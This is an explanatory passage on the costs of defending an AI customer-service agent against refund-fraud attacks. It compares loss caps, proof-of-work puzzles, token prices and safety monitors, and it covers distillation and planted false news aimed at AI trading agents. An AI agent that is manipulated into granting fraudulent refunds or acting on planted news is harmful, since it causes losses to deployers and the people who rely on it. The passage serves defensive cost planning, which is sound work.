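| Time until the retailer fixes the weakness | Loss without a stop | Maximum loss with a stop at 80 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $8,375 | $4,800 |
| Four hours | $33,500 | $4,800 |
| One day | $201,000 | $4,800 |
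| One week | $1.4 million | $33,600 |

The one-week figure for an agent with a stop assumes that staff restore its power to grant refunds every morning without finding the cause. By comparison, doubling the price of accounts adds only $25 to the average cost of the search.

A ceiling limits the loss but may not deter the attacker. If the attacker can gain $4,800, a search that takes up to 60,000 sessions on average is still worth paying for. To make a 500-session search unprofitable, the retailer would have to limit the total to under $40, less than the value of one refund.

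Successful attacks also spread quickly. Chen and colleagues observed players copying them over two weeks in the game Tensor Trust, and 81% of the copying took place within the first day. Those players were people playing for points, whereas a program could repeat a successful attack within seconds.

A deployer can account for this spread when it forecasts its losses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) outlines a simulation in which attempts start at random times and become more likely to succeed the longer the attacker works on them. Progress is slow while the safeguards hold. On a chosen date, a general method of defeating them becomes public, and from then on all new and unfinished attempts proceed as if the safeguards were gone. The deployer could vary that date and the repair time to estimate how much a faster response would save.

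### Making each request cost computing time

A deployer can also slow attackers down without charging customers. In a proof-of-work scheme, a visitor's device must solve a computational puzzle before it gets an answer. Computer scientists proposed the idea in the early 1990s to fight junk email, because a delay of a few seconds hardly affects someone who sends one message but adds up for someone who sends a million.

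Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, adapted the idea to slow down people who copy image-recognition models. The puzzle gets harder as a user draws more information from the model:

1. The user sends a query, and the service estimates how much the answer would reveal about the model's training data. To do this, it has up to 250 separately trained models vote on the answer. The more they disagree, the more the answer reveals.
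2. The service adds the estimate to the user's total and compares that total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries.
3. It chooses a puzzle whose expected solving time grows exponentially with the difference.
4. The user's device looks for a piece of text which, when added to the service's own text and put through a hash function, gives a result that starts with k zeros in binary. This takes an average of 2^k tries, so each extra zero doubles the work.
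5. The service checks the solution with a single calculation and releases the answer.

The results for a model that recognises handwritten digits show how much depends on the attacker's data:

| Source of the queries | Number of queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | |
| Attacker with unrelated pictures | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 21,283 seconds | 98.7% |
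| Attacker with digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The attacker who had unrelated pictures needed almost six hours. The attacker who had real digits made a better copy and was slowed by only 14%, the same as the ordinary user. Refund attackers resemble the second attacker because their messages look like those of genuine customers.

The scheme also keeps a total for each user, so an attacker can reset it by opening new accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest preventing this by setting the difficulty for each query separately, but they leave testing the idea to future work.

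Cheap hardware is a bigger problem. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one graphics processor solves hash puzzles about 3,500 times as fast as one core of an ordinary processor. If the retailer requires a puzzle that takes a customer's laptop ten seconds, an attacker with a graphics processor could solve the day's 5,000 puzzles in about 14 seconds. An attacker without one could rent ordinary processor cores at $0.016 an hour each, the lowest price the researchers found, and solve all 5,000 for 22 cents.

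Customers would wait a combined 56 hours to start the retailer's 20,000 genuine sessions. Someone whose phone is three times slower than the laptop would wait 30 seconds instead of 10. The attacker makes an average profit of four cents per session, and the puzzle would have to keep a rented core busy for two and a half hours to eliminate that profit.

Maleki and colleagues propose a different kind of puzzle, a verifiable delay function, whose steps must run one after another, so faster hardware helps much less. They estimate the advantage at two to eight times for ordinary processors and about 28 times for a hypothetical specialised chip. Every account must solve a new puzzle in each period before a shared deadline, so an attacker with many active accounts needs many processors running at once.

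Recurring puzzles address a weakness of sign-up checks, which an attacker pays for only once. However, they add little to the attacker's costs. A 50-cent account that lasts ten days costs five cents a day, while hourly puzzles cost less than a cent per account per month. If the attacker's processors are seven times as fast as the slowest supported device, 500 accounts need only about 72 cores. The method is better suited to systems in which an attacker needs a million accounts active at once.

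Websites still use simple puzzles as one layer of defence. *Anubis*, a program that makes visitors' browsers calculate hashes, can raise the cost of large-scale crawling, but Fayolle and colleagues note that its documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods. *NGCaptcha* (2025) combines an image-recognition task with a hash puzzle that takes a browser one or two seconds.

A deployer can also waste an attacker's money with decoys. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes false knowledge that a deployer creates once for each subject. The larger the budget of an attacker trying to copy the model, the more queries the attacker wastes on this false knowledge. But the deployer also pays to answer those queries, which the comparison leaves out. At the retailer, each wasted session would cost the attacker three cents and the retailer ten cents.

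### What a conversation costs at current prices

A support conversation uses far more tokens than the customer sees, because the model rereads everything before each reply. In the customer-service tests in *Think Before You Act*, agents running on Claude models read an average of about 65,000 to 178,000 tokens per conversation and wrote about 2,000. The table applies list prices from autumn 2026, published by OpenAI and Anthropic, to the shortest and longest of these averages:

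| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Shorter conversation | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.007 | $0.02 |
| GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | $0.14 | $0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $0.29 | $0.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $0.72 | $1.89 |

These are rough figures, since models differ in how they divide text into tokens and how many steps they take. Model developers charge less for text the model has recently processed. If 90% of the input qualified for this discount, the longer conversation with Opus 5.5 would cost about 17 cents instead of 76. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers, recommends that model for support chat. The example retailer's ten cents per session is therefore plausible, but could be too low for complicated requests.

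Simple conversations are cheaper. An older example from Anthropic assumes about 3,700 tokens per conversation, or 37 million tokens for 10,000 conversations. At the stated price of $3 per million input tokens, that would cost at least $111, or about one cent per conversation. The example incorrectly gives the total as $22.20.

Many deployers buy a finished agent instead, and the way the vendor charges determines who pays for failed attacks. Fin's *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison*, by a vendor comparing itself with its rivals, lists the following prices:

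- Freshdesk charges $0.10 per session, so the 5,000 attack sessions would cost the retailer $500.
- Salesforce charges $2 per conversation, which would make them cost $10,000. Salesforce's *Agentforce for Service Pricing* gives a British price of £1.60.
- Fin charges $0.99 for each resolved request. The attack could cost almost nothing or nearly $5,000, depending on whether a refused refund counts as resolved.

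A retailer that pays per conversation should ask the vendor whether it charges for sessions that the retailer's own software identifies as attacks.

The attacker's side of the conversation is cheaper because the attacking model doesn't read the shop's policy or tool results. A session in which it reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs three cents with GPT-6 Sol and 0.15 cents with GPT-6 Luna. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in tests of agents that operate a computer for simulated users. The agents cost an average of $1.60 per task, more than 20 times as much as the models that played the users and judged the results.

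The gap between the two sides' costs may grow. Gartner (2026), a research company, predicts that generative AI will cost customer service departments more than $3 per resolved request by 2030. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices and customers' requests to become more complex. An attacker would face some of the same price rises but could switch to any cheap model that writes a convincing story.

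### What monitoring, review and extra checks cost

Automatic monitoring has become much cheaper. Anthropic's first such system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate models to check requests and answers for help with weapons of mass destruction. It added about 23% to the cost of running the protected model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that costs 3.5% as much as a similar earlier one. If that earlier system cost about as much as Anthropic's first, the new one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

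Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A very cheap detector checks every conversation using the protected model's internal calculations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. A deployer that rents its model usually can't access those calculations, but a version that used two ordinary models instead cost 27.8% as much as the earlier system, or about 6.4% of the cost of running the protected model.

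These percentages depend on the model being protected. Monitoring would take up a larger share of the bill for a retailer that uses a very cheap model for conversations. The results also do not show how well such a monitor would recognise refund fraud.

Human attention costs more. Fin puts an average contact with a human agent at $6, compared with 50 cents for a chatbot. The table uses that figure to estimate the cost of several defences on an ordinary day at the example retailer, when its agent costs $2,000 to run:

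| Defence | Assumption | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage monitor | 6.4% of the agent's cost | $128 |
| Staff review all goodwill refunds | 40 reviews | $240 |
| Step-up check for flagged customers | 10 of 200 give up, losing $40 each | $400 |
| Staff review all flagged sessions | 200 reviews | $1,200 |

Reviewing every flagged session would cost more each day than the original one-day attack. Reviewing only the goodwill refunds costs a fifth as much and covers the payments that code can't check. An automatic stop costs almost nothing on days when it doesn't trigger.

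*From Hype to ROI* (2026) models the use of AI in security operations, including the time staff spend checking the AI's output and fixing its mistakes, and finds that adoption loses money in most configurations. A monitor that prevents a few refunds but takes up an employee's whole day could also lose the retailer money.

The assumption about lost sales is the weakest in the table, because there seems to be little public evidence on how many customers an extra check drives away. The nearest recent figure comes from a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, in which 87% said that companies using generative AI for customer service must let people reach a human agent. This suggests that a check customers can't get around could be costly, but the survey didn't measure lost sales.

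The retailer can measure the check's effect on sales by showing it to a random half of flagged customers and comparing what the two groups buy over the next few months. It should keep the refund limits for both groups during the test. If 5% of customers shown the check gave up, at a loss of $40 each, showing it in all 20,000 genuine sessions instead of only the flagged ones would raise the cost from $400 to $40,000 a day.

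### Attackers who do not seek profit

Making an attack unprofitable doesn't stop attackers who never expected a profit. Some want to harm a company, embarrass it or show that they can break its agent. Others work for an organisation that values the result more than the money, such as an AI lab that copies a competitor's model by training on its answers. Some of these distillers were willing to pay Anthropic for answers, so it could lose revenue by turning them away.

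Attackers can also cause harm much more easily than they can profit from it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studied AI agents that trade on financial news. Writing a false news item with a language model costs less than a cent, and each agent that falls for it places about $16,000 in orders. To profit from those orders, the attacker would need capital and access to a broker, and might make only about $10 per agent. Defenders who plan around the attacker's likely profit would greatly underestimate the damage.

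For these attackers, the deployer should compare its own loss per session with the attacker's cost. At eight cents per session, including accounts, the retailer's figures are as follows:

| What happens in each attack session | Retailer's loss | Loss per dollar the attacker spends |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers and refuses | $0.10 | $1.25 |
| The agent also grants a $60 refund 0.2% of the time | $0.22 | $2.75 |
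| The vendor charges $2 per conversation | $2.00 | $25 |
| The agent passes every session to a person | $6.10 | $76 |

An attacker who spends $400 to flood the retailer's staff with requests could therefore create about $30,000 worth of work. The retailer can reduce this by limiting how many times each account can ask for a person.

An attacker who wants attention may publish a working method instead of using it, and people who want money can then copy it. The retailer then has to stop many separate campaigns at once. Blocking the first attacker's accounts would achieve little, but a daily ceiling on total refunds across all accounts would still limit the retailer's losses.
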